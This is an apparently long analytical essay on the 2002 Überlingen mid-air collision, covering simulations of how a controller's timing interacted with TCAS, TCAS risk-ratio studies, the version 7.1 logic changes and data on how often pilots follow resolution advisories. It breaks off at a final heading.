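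But air traffic control is not usually like this. Controllers normally have time and space, since they can turn an aircraft, slow it down or tell it to circle. *Accidents, Normal* gives air traffic control as an example of a system that became less tightly coupled when separation rules and narrow routes became feasible. Perrow was undecided. Clancey and colleagues quote him as writing that the airways are "neither very tightly coupled nor complexly interactive", and a few pages later that they are high on both counts.

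Clancey and colleagues resolve this by treating coupling as a property of a situation that can change by the minute. In their account, the Zurich control room became tightly coupled as it lost people and equipment. Skyguide had allowed a controller to work alone in the daytime, provided that a supervisor was present and the radar and alarms were fully working. It never approved the practice at night, and on 1 July 2002 none of the conditions held. They borrow the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" for the way a group comes to accept a departure from the rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. They add that some of the pressure was only in the controller's mind. He could have told the Airbus to circle while he sorted out the telephones, but he acted as if the handover couldn't wait.

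This interpretation makes the theory fit but weakens it. Perrow wanted to identify dangerous kinds of system, such as nuclear plants, and argued that society should abandon or drastically redesign those with the potential for catastrophe. If coupling depends on the situation, almost any collision will look tightly coupled in its last minute, and the theory no longer helps identify dangerous systems.

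Überlingen also fails a stricter test in *Accidents, Normal*, which is that nobody has done anything seriously wrong in a pure system accident. *Accidents, Normal* excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Skyguide's managers had tolerated a lone controller at night for years, which looks like the same sort of mistake. The interaction between TCAS and the controller was also foreseeable, because it had nearly caused a collision off Yaizu 17 months earlier. It would be more accurate to say that an ordinary organisational failure let a complex interaction develop than to call Überlingen a system accident, as Clancey and colleagues do.

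Two of Perrow's other ideas hold up better. He argued that safety devices often create new interactions because engineers add them to existing systems, and TCAS is a good example, whatever its overall benefit. He also described a dilemma in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central decisions that people follow without debate, because there is no time for anything else, while complex interactions require people on the spot who can work out what is happening. A rule that crews must always follow the RA favours the central decision, and it works well as long as the designers foresaw the situation.

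### A simulation of the night

To study how timing affected the outcome, Clancey and colleagues built the Brahms Generalized Überlingen Model. Brahms is a programming language and simulator from the early 1990s for modelling how people work. It represents what each person is doing, where, and for how long, whereas most such tools represent a job as a task that passes from one worker to the next. In Brahms, a controller handing a flight over to an airport tower moves to a particular desk, dials, waits and asks an assistant for another number.

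The model contains the pilots of each aircraft, two Zurich controllers, and the layout of the control room and the cockpits. The aircraft, radar, telephones, STCA and TCAS are separate objects, each with its own behaviour. The simulator keeps facts separate from beliefs, so a controller can believe the telephones work when they are out of order, and find out only when he tries to make a call.

Rules determine what each person does next, and every activity has a priority. The simulated controller's highest priority is resolving a conflict he has noticed (100), followed by answering a pilot who has just entered the sector (60), responding to a pilot's report of an RA (50), the landing Airbus (40), other flights (10) and watching the radar (5). He therefore looks for conflicts only when he has nothing else to do. When he does, he treats two aircraft as a conflict if they are less than 25 nautical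 miles apart and within 1,500 feet vertically.

Many activities have a minimum and a maximum duration, and the simulator picks a random value in between. A pilot takes one or two seconds to read the autopilot setting and another one or two to switch it off. For some activities the range covers several minutes. The same starting conditions therefore produce a different history each time.

The modellers define a scenario by setting the initial facts and beliefs. They can choose whether the telephones and the visual STCA work, whether one controller or two are on duty, when each flight departs, and whether a pilot believes that TCAS overrides the controller. For the Überlingen scenario, they used the conditions of that night and put the Tupolev and the Boeing on crossing paths.

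### What happened in ten runs

Clancey and colleagues published ten runs of this scenario, leaving out a few in which the aircraft were not on a collision course. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft crossed less than 100 feet apart vertically, to allow for uncertainty about their exact positions. The recorded altitudes came in steps of 128 feet.

The table lists the runs in order of when the controller started speaking to the Tupolev's crew. He told them to descend in every run. The times come from the published logs.

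| Run | Controller starts speaking | Tupolev's autopilot off | RA for the Boeing | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 s before the RA | 62 s before | Climb | 534 feet at the RA, then growing |
| 1 | 62 s before | 54 s before | Climb | 454 feet at the RA, then growing |
| 2 | 42 s before | 34 s before | Climb | 270 feet at the RA, then growing |
| 9 | 13 s before | 5 s before | Descend | Over 200 feet at the crossing |
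| 5 | 8 s before | At the RA | Descend | Under 20 feet: collision |
| 8 | 8 s before | At the RA | Descend | Under 50 feet: collision |
| 4 | 6 s before | 5 s after | Descend | Just over 100 feet at the crossing |
| 7 | 4 s before | 4 s after | Descend | Just over 100 feet at the crossing |
| 6 | 12 s after | 22 s after | Descend | Over 600 feet at the crossing |
| 10 | 16 s after | 25 s after | Descend | Over 600 feet at the crossing |

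The controller spoke before the TA in runs 1, 2 and 3, between the TA and the RA in runs 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and after the RA in runs 6 and 10. The only two collisions were in the middle group, and in both he started speaking eight seconds before the RA. At Überlingen, the controller started speaking seven seconds before the RA.

The landing Airbus explains some of this variation, because it kept the controller away from the radar. In run 3 it didn't call until after the TA, when he had already dealt with the conflict. But its arrival time doesn't determine the outcome, since it first called 95 seconds before the TA in run 1 and 94 seconds before it in run 5. In run 1 the controller found time to look at the radar and spoke 47 seconds before the TA, while in run 5 he spoke two seconds after it and the aircraft collided. Small differences in how long other tasks took produced opposite results.

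### Why an order just before the RA is the worst

TCAS chooses which aircraft should climb and which should descend based on their measured movements. If the controller speaks early, the Tupolev is already descending when TCAS makes its choice, so TCAS instructs the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend. The controller doesn't need to know anything about TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew don't need to decide which instruction to follow, because both are to descend.

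TCAS can take the controller's order into account only if the aircraft has measurably begun to descend in time. In the model, the Tupolev's pilots switch off the autopilot 8 to 11 seconds after the controller starts speaking, and the aircraft begins to change altitude five seconds later, for a total delay of at least 13 seconds. In the ten runs the RA came 10 to 18 seconds after the TA, so an order given after the TA had little or no chance of affecting TCAS's choice. The real delays were slightly shorter. The controller's first message took seven seconds to say, the pilots switched off the autopilot as it ended, and the Tupolev began to change altitude about four seconds after that. By this reckoning, the controller at Überlingen spoke at least four seconds too late for TCAS to take the descent into account.

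An order after the RA is less dangerous for a different reason. By then the Boeing is already descending on its own RA, and the Tupolev is still level. In runs 6 and 10, the simulated Tupolev crew ignored the RA and the controller then wrongly told them to descend towards the Boeing, but the order came so late that the Boeing was more than 600 feet away vertically when the paths crossed. In some other runs the controller responded even later, so he had already heard a pilot report the RA and took it into account.

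The danger lies in between, when the order comes early enough to start the Tupolev's descent at about the same time as the Boeing's but too late for TCAS to detect it. *Simulating Cognitive Complexity in Work Systems* (Clancey, 2014) concludes that the whole system is especially vulnerable when a controller speaks a few seconds before an RA, because TCAS takes no account of what people are saying and deciding. Clancey adds that none of the Brahms models built over two decades had been so sensitive to timing.

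The Tupolev was descending at about 30 feet per second near the end, so starting its descent a second earlier or later changed the gap between the aircraft by about 30 feet. Under the 100-foot definition, the aircraft collide if the Tupolev starts within about three seconds either side of when it did at Überlingen. Real aircraft have to come much closer than 100 feet to touch, so the real period was shorter. In both simulated collisions, the Tupolev's autopilot went off two seconds before the Boeing's, as it did at Überlingen. In runs 4 and 7 the Tupolev started four or five seconds later than that, relative to the Boeing, and the aircraft missed by just over 100 feet. In run 9 it started six seconds earlier, and they missed by more than 200 feet.

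The Tupolev had left 18 minutes late and the Boeing six minutes late, and Clancey and colleagues calculate that a one-minute difference for either aircraft would also have prevented the collision. But the same is true of almost any collision, so this doesn't help prevent future ones. The timing of the controller's order is more informative because the same pattern can recur wherever a controller notices a conflict late.

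### How far to trust the runs

The model matches the accident well in some respects. The simulated RAs came at an average distance of 6.96 nautical miles, against 7.11 in reality, and the two simulated collisions came 34 and 35 seconds after the RA, against 36. But part of the match was inevitable, because the model uses descent rates copied from the BFU's tables for both aircraft. Clancey and colleagues had tried to model how the pilots flew the descent, but they had no data connecting the changing descent rates to the pilots' actions. With the copied rates, the aircraft collide whenever the two descents start at about the same relative times as on the night of the accident. The collisions in runs 5 and 8 therefore confirm that the modellers reproduced the timing, but they are not independent evidence of what crews would do.

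Clancey and colleagues also did not leave to chance the small height difference that decided which aircraft TCAS told to descend. In the runs where the controller spoke after the TA, the aircraft were only 3 to 9 feet apart in height, and the modellers had tuned the model so that the same one was higher in nearly every run. The ten runs therefore cannot show how often TCAS would have agreed with the controller's late order by chance.

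The simulated crews are much simpler than real ones. The Tupolev's simulated pilots never follow their RA, even when the controller gives no order. Clancey and colleagues, like the BFU, think the real crew would probably have climbed in that case. The simulation also has no copilot who objects and no pilot who hesitates at the controls.

The simulation also has timing errors. In Brahms, a radio exchange takes at least seven seconds, and a simulated pilot cannot act while listening. As a result, the Tupolev's crew switch off the autopilot an average of nine seconds after the controller starts speaking, instead of the real seven. Two seconds is a large error when three seconds separate a collision from a miss, and Clancey and colleagues accept that correcting it could change which runs end in a collision. In runs 1 to 3, judging by the published altitudes, the simulated Tupolev also descends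 at only about 10 feet per second before the RA, roughly a third of the real rate. With a realistic descent, an order given a minute before the RA might have prevented it.

The proportion of two collisions in five runs means very little, because even if the runs were a fair sample, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. The finding that there are three cases, depending on when the controller speaks, is better supported. It follows from how TCAS chooses a direction and how long an aircraft takes to respond, so it would hold even if the simulated controller were a poor copy of a real one.

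### Searching the possibilities systematically

Ten random runs sample only some of what a system might do, so they can easily miss something. Rungta, Brat and colleagues (2013), in *Aviation Safety*, therefore applied model checking to the same Brahms model to try to work through every possibility. They changed the simulator so that it returned to each point where an activity's duration could vary and followed the alternatives one by one.

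Generating one complete history, or trace, took about 15 minutes, and the researchers estimated that covering all of them would take a few weeks. They therefore tried only the minimum, median and maximum duration for each activity. The number of combinations still grows quickly. Five activities would give 243 combinations, or about two and a half days of computing.

About a third of the traces ended in a collision, but this is not an estimate of the chance of a collision on a similar night. Rungta and colleagues had set up the scenario to recreate the accident, with one controller, no visual STCA and two aircraft on crossing paths, and they point out that a large share of collisions is to be expected. The method also gives a trace in which every task takes its longest possible time the same weight as one in which every task takes a typical time, although the two would not be equally likely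 in real life. The figure does show that once the control room was in the state they modelled, many different sets of task durations led to a collision.

In all ten runs, the controller finished handing over the Airbus only after the RA, but according to Clancey and colleagues, the real controller had finished before the TA. The systematic search also found traces in which he finishes before the TA. In some of these he resolves the conflict, and in others the aircraft still collide. Handling the Airbus therefore made the problem worse, but finishing with it a little earlier would not necessarily have been enough. Rungta and colleagues place more weight on the lack of a supervisor, whose job would have been to find out what the maintenance had switched off.

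Other methods have different limitations. Rungta and colleagues note that experiments with real controllers are expensive, involve few people and cover only a small range of situations. Some formal models of people working with machines could handle only one operator at a time, so they could not represent the interaction that mattered at Überlingen. Brahms can represent several people with different and mistaken beliefs, but it contains only the behaviours that a modeller chose to include.

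In the 2013 model, only the durations varied randomly. Rungta and colleagues planned to add human and machine errors, such as a missing controller or a failed telephone, each with its own probability. To estimate risk from the results, they would also need to know how often controllers intervene in the last seconds before an RA, and how often crews then follow the controller instead of TCAS.

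## Can an advisory itself create a hazard?

At Überlingen, the Boeing descended into the Tupolev's path only because its crew followed an RA. An advisory can therefore help cause a collision as well as prevent one. Engineers estimate both effects by simulating the same encounter between two aircraft with and without TCAS and comparing the results.

### The risk ratio

The simulations count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. About one in ten of these would be a real collision, according to Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. The main result is the risk ratio:

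$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near collision with TCAS})}{P(\text{near collision without TCAS})}$$

A risk ratio of 0 would mean perfect protection, and a ratio of 1 would mean no benefit. Near collisions that occur with TCAS are either unresolved, meaning they would also have occurred without it, or induced, meaning they occur only with it. Dividing the number of each kind by the number of near collisions that would occur without TCAS gives an unresolved risk and an induced risk, which add up to the risk ratio. The advisory is not always the cause of an induced near collision, because an altimeter error can leave two aircraft too close even when the manoeuvre increased the distance between them.

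The result depends on which encounters engineers simulate, so they build a statistical "encounter model" from radar data. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used nine months of US radar data covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. Its model represents how altitude, speed, turns and climbs are related in real traffic, and generates new encounters of about a minute each. The study simulated 500,000 of these, with pilots who either responded as TCAS assumes or ignored their RAs.

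For version 7.0, the risk ratio was 1.61 per cent when both crews responded, of which 1.30 was unresolved and 0.31 induced. When one crew ignored its RA, the ratio rose to 9.85 per cent, of which 5.36 was unresolved and 4.49 induced. When the other aircraft had no TCAS, the ratio was 12.46 per cent. These figures agree with the estimate by Katz and colleagues that TCAS cuts the risk about 62-fold when both aircraft have it and both crews follow their RAs, and about 8-fold when only one aircraft has it. TCAS prevents more than 300 near collisions for each one it induces when both crews respond, but about 21 when one crew ignores its RA.

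Other encounter models give different results for the same software:

| Encounter model | Both crews respond | One crew ignores its RA | Other aircraft has no TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2008 | 1.6% | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| US, early 1990s | 2.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| European | 2.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| ICAO | 1.0% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

Part of the difference between Europe and the United States comes from the traffic. In the US model, 60 to 75 per cent of aircraft are in level flight, compared with 35 to 55 per cent in the European one, and TCAS predicts an aircraft's altitude less accurately when its vertical speed is changing. In Espindle and colleagues' own model, the risk ratio against intruders without TCAS was 10.8 per cent if the intruder was level and 16.1 per cent if it was not.

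The choice of model does not fully explain the differences, though. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a study for EUROCONTROL, also used an ICAO encounter model but obtained 11.0 per cent where the table has 42.2. The absolute values are therefore rough, and it is safer to compare two versions of TCAS within one set of simulations.

Slow, weak responses to an advisory also add to induced risk. Zeitlin and colleagues simulated crews who waited nine seconds and then climbed or descended at no more than 500 feet per minute. TCAS induced about 100 times as many near collisions when both crews did this as when both responded promptly, and about 40 times as many when one crew responded properly and the other did nothing.

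### When both aircraft move the same way

Version 7.0 was the first that could reverse an advisory when both aircraft had TCAS. The previous version, 6.04a, could do so only when the other aircraft lacked it. According to Chabert, analysts in Europe noticed in early 2000 that the new feature often failed in the situation where it was most needed.

The hazard arises when two aircraft converge at the same level, TCAS orders one to climb and the other to descend, and a late instruction from the controller sends the first aircraft down as well. Both descend at similar speeds, so the vertical gap between them opens only if the crew following TCAS is told to climb. The analysts predicted this from simulations and then found it in real encounters off Yaizu in January 2001, over Belgium and France later that year, over Germany in February 2002, and at Überlingen. In the second half of 2002 they found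 the same failure in encounters where only one aircraft had a working TCAS.

Clancey and colleagues list the conditions that version 7.0 placed on a reversal. It could come no earlier than nine seconds after the first RA and no later than four seconds before the predicted collision, which left about 23 seconds at Überlingen. Two other conditions blocked it there. Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address, the Tupolev, could start a reversal, and its computer kept the existing advisory because the climb that the crew were supposed to be flying would have given enough room. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction already, and they stayed within 100 feet of each other throughout. The designers had set such limits because crews would lose trust in a system that often reversed its advisories.

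In 2000, before the collision, EUROCONTROL's contractors had drafted a change to the logic, CP112, but because of the address rule it would have helped in only about half of the cases. Chabert's team developed it into CP112E ("enhanced"), which became part of version 7.1. Each computer now compares its own aircraft's vertical speed with the advisory it has issued. If the aircraft is moving the wrong way, the computer projects its path from its actual movement instead of from the movement the advisory calls for.

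The new logic also uses both aircraft's current vertical speeds to predict how far apart they will be at closest approach. If the predicted gap is too small, it can consider a reversal even when the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other and even if its own aircraft has the higher address. The reversed RA then goes to the crew who have been following their original RA correctly, as *TCAS II version 7.1* explains. CP112E also makes reversals harder to trigger when an RA takes the aircraft through each other's altitude and both crews obey. Version 7.0 sometimes reversed the RA halfway through such a crossing and reduced the gap, so the new logic allows more time for the first RA to work.

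Chabert concludes that either CP112 or CP112E could have helped at Überlingen. The benefit is smaller across all encounters in which one crew ignores its RA, because the two aircraft climb or descend together in only some of those encounters. CP112E reduced the risk ratio from 23.1 to 20.2 per cent in the European model and from 42.2 to 32.0 per cent in the ICAO model. In the 2008 US model, all of version 7.1 reduced it only from 9.85 to 9.61 per cent.

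Zeitlin and colleagues also report a simulation of encounters prone to this failure. CP112E reduced near collisions by 46 per cent overall, but by only 24 per cent in the lowest layer of airspace, where the RA comes 15 to 20 seconds before closest approach and the computer has little time to detect that a crew is disobeying. When the crews reacted slowly, the overall reduction was about 10 per cent.

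If crews always followed their RAs, CP112E would cause more near collisions than it prevented, at least in the European model, though both numbers would be tiny. It prevents more than it causes once more than about 1 per cent of crews fail to comply, which is the case in practice. CP112E also raised the risk ratio against aircraft without TCAS from 9.3 to 9.8 per cent in the older US model, but lowered it in the other models.

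The urgency of the change depended on how often the failure occurred, and the evidence for that was thin. One large European airline had two cases in 14 months, over about 420,000 flight hours. Extrapolated to all European traffic, that rate gives nearly 60 cases a year. EUROCONTROL's analysts assumed that the two aircraft were equally likely to pass each other anywhere within a rectangle 223 feet high and 4,860 feet wide, of which the near-collision zone fills 4.6 per cent. Taking one in ten near collisions to be an actual collision, they estimated one mid-air collision in Europe every four years.

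An estimate based on two cases is imprecise. With the 95 per cent confidence limits that Zeitlin and colleagues give for the frequency, the same calculation gives anything from one collision a year to one every 30 years. MIT Lincoln Laboratory argued in a white paper that the estimate was too pessimistic, because EUROCONTROL had chosen the rectangle badly and US radar data did not support the assumption of an even spread. The objection looks sound, since a collision every four years would be one per 45 million flight hours from this cause alone, while Katz and colleagues put the present worldwide rate for jets at one per 650 million from all causes, although their figure is for the period after the change.

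Still, nobody disputed that the failure was real. FlightGlobal reported that researchers had identified eight more cases in Europe over five years in which "collision was only avoided by chance". But European regulators proposed to require version 7.1 only from March 2012 in new aircraft and December 2015 in existing ones, some 15 years after the fix was first drafted.

### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

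Version 7.0 introduced another hazard with an advisory that was meant to be gentle. An aircraft climbing quickly towards another often needed only to climb more slowly, so TCAS could limit its vertical speed to 2,000, 1,000 or 500 feet per minute. The crew could then continue towards the altitude the controller had assigned. The spoken order was always "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and the pilots had to look at a green band on the vertical speed indicator to find the new speed.

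The advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" did not say whether to speed up or slow down. Espindle and colleagues report that European monitoring between 2001 and 2005 found an unexpectedly high number of pilots changing their vertical speed in the wrong direction, for example by climbing faster when they should have climbed more slowly. This error turns a mild precaution into a move towards the other aircraft.

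The remedy, CP115, is the other main change in version 7.1. It replaces the three intermediate limits with a single instruction, "Level off, level off", and the display shows a vertical speed of zero. This is easier to understand, but it disrupts the flight more, which the designers of version 7.0 had wanted to avoid. An aircraft that stops its climb early near a busy airport might get in the way of a third aircraft.

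Espindle and colleagues looked for such cases around Boston. Over 16 months, a radar recorded 3,425 encounters with RAs, including 518 with an "Adjust vertical speed" order. When they replayed these in simulation, 239 produced an RA, and 111 of those produced an "Adjust" order. In 83 of these, the order was already to stop climbing or descending, so CP115 would have made no difference. Of the remaining 28 cases, 19 had another aircraft within 10 nautical miles and 10,000 feet.

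"Level off" did not cause an RA with a third aircraft in any of the 19 cases. The gap between the original two aircraft shrank in only one of the 28 cases, by about 50 feet. This is reassuring, but 19 cases are too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 15 per cent. Even at that rate, such RAs would be rare, because CP115 affects fewer than 4 per cent of RAs around Boston. EUROCONTROL had reached the same conclusion from part of the same data.

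These simulations cannot show whether crews understand the new order better than the old one, because the simulated pilots always either flew the "Adjust" order correctly or ignored it. The small improvement that Espindle and colleagues found when both crews obeyed, from 1.61 to 1.59 per cent, comes only from the larger gap that levelling off creates. Any benefit from clearer wording would be additional.

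### Fast climbs towards a safe level

An RA can also occur when nobody has made a mistake. For example, the aircraft described earlier climbs at 3,000 feet per minute towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft. If TCAS projects that the two will be at the same altitude in 30 seconds, that can be enough for an RA if they are also converging horizontally.

How close the projection comes to an alert depends on the vertical speed $v$ and the rate $a$ at which the aircraft slows its climb. It must start to level off at a distance $v^2/2a$ below its assigned level. At that moment the projected time to equal altitude is

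$$T = \frac{1000 + v^2/2a}{v} = \frac{1000}{v} + \frac{v}{2a}$$

with distances in feet and times in seconds. In the example, $v$ is 50 feet per second and the aircraft starts to level off 500 feet early, so $a$ is 2.5 feet per second squared and $T$ is 20 + 10 = 30 seconds. After that the projected time grows, because the aircraft is slowing. Above 20,000 feet the threshold for an RA is 35 seconds, so the alert sounds even before the aircraft begins to level off.

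At half the speed, 1,500 feet per minute, the same formula gives 40 + 5 = 45 seconds. The crew would still receive a TA, whose threshold is 48 seconds, but not an RA. An aircraft that slows at the same rate would trigger an RA only above about 2,150 feet per minute.

An RA triggered by an aircraft climbing towards a level below another aircraft is unnecessary if the climbing aircraft levels off as planned, and it can do harm. TCAS usually orders the climbing aircraft to slow or stop its climb, which its crew were about to do anyway. In version 7.0 this order was worded "Adjust vertical speed", so a crew in no danger could misread it and climb towards the aircraft above. TCAS may also order the level aircraft to climb, which in busy airspace takes it towards any aircraft cruising 1,000 feet higher.

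Suppressing these alerts would be a mistake because, until the last few seconds, TCAS cannot distinguish an aircraft that is about to level off from one whose pilots have set the wrong altitude. The second is one of the cases TCAS is meant to catch.

The remedies therefore change how the aircraft is flown. ICAO recommends that crews who know of another aircraft at the next level keep their vertical speed below 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet. This works if the crew remember to do it, but otherwise the autopilot may hold a high vertical speed until shortly before the assigned level. Airbus has developed an altitude-capture function that prevents many of these alerts. If a TA sounds while the aircraft is approaching its selected altitude, the autopilot starts to reduce the vertical speed earlier than usual, and the projected time rises before it reaches the threshold for an RA.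 Unlike TCAS, the autopilot has data on the altitude at which the pilots intend to stop.

### A third aircraft

TCAS was designed to handle several threats at once. Katz and colleagues explain that it first works out an RA for each intruder separately. If the RAs all point the same way, it issues the strongest. If they conflict, it uses a set of rules to choose a compromise. For example, it may instruct an aircraft with one intruder above and another below not to climb or descend.

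In *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis*, Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith (2009) searched the US radar data for aircraft that had two encounters within ten seconds of each other. They found 3,803 cases, or about one for every hundred ordinary encounters. More than 95 per cent involved three aircraft, and one involved seven. There was too little data to build a full three-aircraft model, so they took two-aircraft encounters from the existing model and added a plausible third aircraft. Only the first aircraft carried TCAS.

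Of a million generated encounters, the analysis covered the 253,720 in which TCAS had to deal with both intruders. The third aircraft raised the number of unresolved near collisions from 316 to 700 and the number of induced ones from 203 to 1,055. Some increase was inevitable because there were two aircraft to hit instead of one, but the roughly fivefold rise in induced near collisions suggests that avoiding one intruder often increased the danger from the other.

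In one simulated encounter, TCAS ordered a descent to avoid one intruder, then detected a second below and ordered the crew neither to climb nor to descend. The aircraft cleared the first intruder but had a near collision with the second. If TCAS had started tracking the second intruder earlier, it might have issued the later order in time to avoid both.

The risk ratio in these encounters was 13.3 per cent. It would have been 2.7 per cent if TCAS could have avoided each intruder independently, which is physically impossible, and 72 per cent if it had responded to only one of them. The raw counts give a ratio nearer 4 per cent, so Billingsley and colleagues presumably calculated the two sets of figures differently. The rules for several threats help a great deal, even though they can induce a near collision. Version 7.1 made little difference, lowering the ratio only from 13.33 to 13.27 per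 cent.

In *Coloured Petri Net-based Traffic Collision Avoidance System encounter model*, Tang, Piera and Guasch examined how, rather than how often, obeying TCAS could lead to a collision. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens can move from place to place when certain conditions hold. "Coloured" tokens carry data, here an aircraft's position, speed and time. A computer can follow every permitted move and list all the situations the model can reach. Every aircraft in the model has TCAS and every crew follows its RA perfectly after five seconds, so better discipline would not prevent any remaining collision.

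Tang and colleagues sorted the collisions into types. They found 2 types for three aircraft, 8 for four, 24 for five, 64 for six and 160 for seven, which fits the formula $(n-2)\,2^{n-2}$ for $n$ aircraft. These counts show how quickly the possibilities multiply in crowded airspace, but they don't measure how likely a collision is. Tang and colleagues also cite the 3,803 radar cases as induced encounters, but Billingsley and colleagues counted encounters with more than one intruder, whatever their cause.

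In a three-aircraft example, one aircraft is level at 14,500 feet, a second is descending towards it and a third is slightly above the first. TCAS issues advisories for the first to descend and the second to climb. This puts the second in conflict with the third, but the new threat appears only four seconds before they collide, and a pilot needs five seconds to react. In a four-aircraft example, two pairs resolve their own conflicts, but their manoeuvres bring one aircraft from each pair together.

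The published positions do not support this. One second after the RA in the first example, the second and third aircraft are already at the same altitude and approaching head-on, with 15 seconds left. Real TCAS units should already have reacted to each other, since the normal warning time at that height is 30 seconds. The second aircraft also keeps descending slowly after its order to climb. In the four-aircraft example, the two that collide would have done so without TCAS. They were only 45 feet apart in altitude before either received an order, and the model counts a vertical gap under 78 feet as a collision if the aircraft also meet horizontally.

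The general argument holds despite these errors. If one avoiding manoeuvre creates a new conflict with less than five seconds to go, a second order cannot help. Nobody knows how often this happens in real traffic. The radar data include encounters between three aircraft, but the near collisions in both studies happened only in simulation. Billingsley and colleagues thought a collision induced by a third aircraft unlikely, because encounters between three aircraft are much rarer than those between two.

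## Do pilots follow the advisories?

In most of those simulations, a crew either complies fully with its RA or ignores it, but real crews often do something in between. Full compliance means responding in the ordered direction, with the promptness and vertical speed assumed in the TCAS logic. Crews can start late, climb or descend too gently, or exceed the ordered speed and carry the aircraft towards the level of a nearby aircraft. They can also do nothing or go the wrong way.

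### What a late or gentle response costs

Because TCAS picks the mildest order that will do, a half-hearted response soon uses up the margin. For an aircraft in level flight, the change of height by closest approach is

$$d = v\,(T - t) - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $T$ is the warning time, $t$ the crew's delay, $v$ the vertical speed they settle at, and $a$ the acceleration, a quarter of gravity or about 8 feet per second squared. The table gives the result in feet for three of the warning times that TCAS uses.

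| Response | 35 seconds (cruising height) | 25 seconds (5,000–10,000 feet) | 15 seconds (just above 1,000 feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed: 5 s delay, 1,500 feet per minute | 710 | 460 | 210 |
| Late: 10 s delay, 1,500 feet per minute | 585 | 335 | 85 |
| Weak: 5 s delay, 750 feet per minute | 365 | 240 | 115 |
| Late and weak: 10 s delay, 750 feet per minute | 305 | 180 | 55 |

At cruising altitude, a gentle response does far more harm than a late one. Near the ground, a late response is worse, because a ten-second delay leaves the crew only five seconds to manoeuvre. TCAS can strengthen an advisory that isn't working, but the crew then has less time to carry it out.

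### What radar has recorded

Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, found that only 13 per cent of recorded pilot responses around Boston met the design assumptions. About 64 per cent were in the right direction but too slow or too weak, and the remaining 23 per cent were in the opposite direction. These figures predate version 7.1, which replaced "Adjust vertical speed" with "Level off".

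The most detailed recent figures come from Europe. An aircraft's transponder can report an RA to ground radar, and *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS Mode Selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a EUROCONTROL study, used 12 months of these reports from the busiest part of European airspace. It found 1,256 first RAs in more than nine million flight hours, or roughly one in 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years.

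Michalski and Drozdowski assessed the 1,176 RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, leaving out 144 that only told the crew to avoid certain vertical speeds. They scored the rest by two methods. Method A applies the published guidance strictly, comparing the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with the speed the RA required. By this method, crews followed 38 per cent of RAs, responded too weakly to 24 per cent, responded too strongly to 5 per cent and flew in the opposite direction in 34 per cent.

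The last figure was the most widely repeated. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder to controllers and pilots from their international federations, said that 34 per cent of crews "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction". If that were literally true, a third of crews would be manoeuvring towards the danger, and TCAS would have a serious problem.

Most of the pilots whose responses Method A counted as opposite were not flying against the RA. Two thirds of the RAs were orders to level off, typically given to aircraft climbing or descending fast towards their assigned level. Their average vertical speed when the RA sounded was above 2,100 feet per minute. A crew climbing at that speed might wait the permitted five seconds and then push over exactly as hard as TCAS assumes. Their climb rate would then fall by about 480 feet per minute every second, so eight seconds after the RA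 they would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Method A counts this correct response as opposite.

Method B first calculates the vertical speed a crew could have reached from their initial vertical speed, given the five-second delay and quarter-g acceleration. It then allows 300 feet per minute for radar error and separates crews who responded weakly from those who did nothing. The table shows how much this changes the results eight seconds after the RA, as percentages of each kind of order.

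| Order | Number | Followed, method A | Followed, method B | Weak, method B | No response, method B | Opposite, method A | Opposite, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22 | 30 | 41 | 24 | 18 | 3 |
| Descend | 122 | 25 | 34 | 35 | 23 | 6 | 4 |
| Level off from a descent | 353 | 42 | 65 | 24 | 5 | 41 | under 1 |
| Level off from a climb | 406 | 44 | 61 | 32 | 3 | 42 | 0 |
| All | 1,029 | 38 | 55 | 31 | 9 | 34 | 1 |

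Method B is the fairer test, though it is lenient. A crew told to level off while climbing at 2,100 feet per minute can still be climbing at 950 after eight seconds and count as following the advisory. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises airlines to use method B on their own flight recordings and planned to add it in 2025 to the dashboard where member airlines compare their data. Onboard recordings would settle much of the disagreement because they show when the RA sounded and what the pilots did with the controls, but for commercial, legal and practical reasons, researchers seldom get them.

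Radar data can make a crew's response look faster or slower than it was. The radar updates every four seconds, so an RA may have sounded up to four seconds before the radar recorded it, in which case the crew had more time to respond than the analysis assumes. The software that smooths the tracks can also make a change of vertical speed appear later than it happened.

Under method B, crews told to climb or descend followed the order in only about a third of cases, and allowing 12 or 16 seconds instead of eight didn't raise the share. Compliance was lowest among aircraft in level flight. Of 38 that were told to climb or descend, two complied within eight seconds, and 24 had not measurably changed their vertical speed. The Boeing's crew over Überlingen, who were also in level flight when told to descend, started down within two seconds.

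By method A, crews followed 48 per cent of second RAs and 38 per cent of first ones, but most second RAs only weakened the first by telling the crew to level off. In 29 cases the second RA called for a climb or descent. Crews flew nine of these correctly, compared with 64 of the 270 first RAs of that kind. Five of the 29 were reversals, for which the logic allows crews just 2.5 seconds to respond. Crews flew two of the five correctly, but five cases are too few for a percentage.

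### How much it matters

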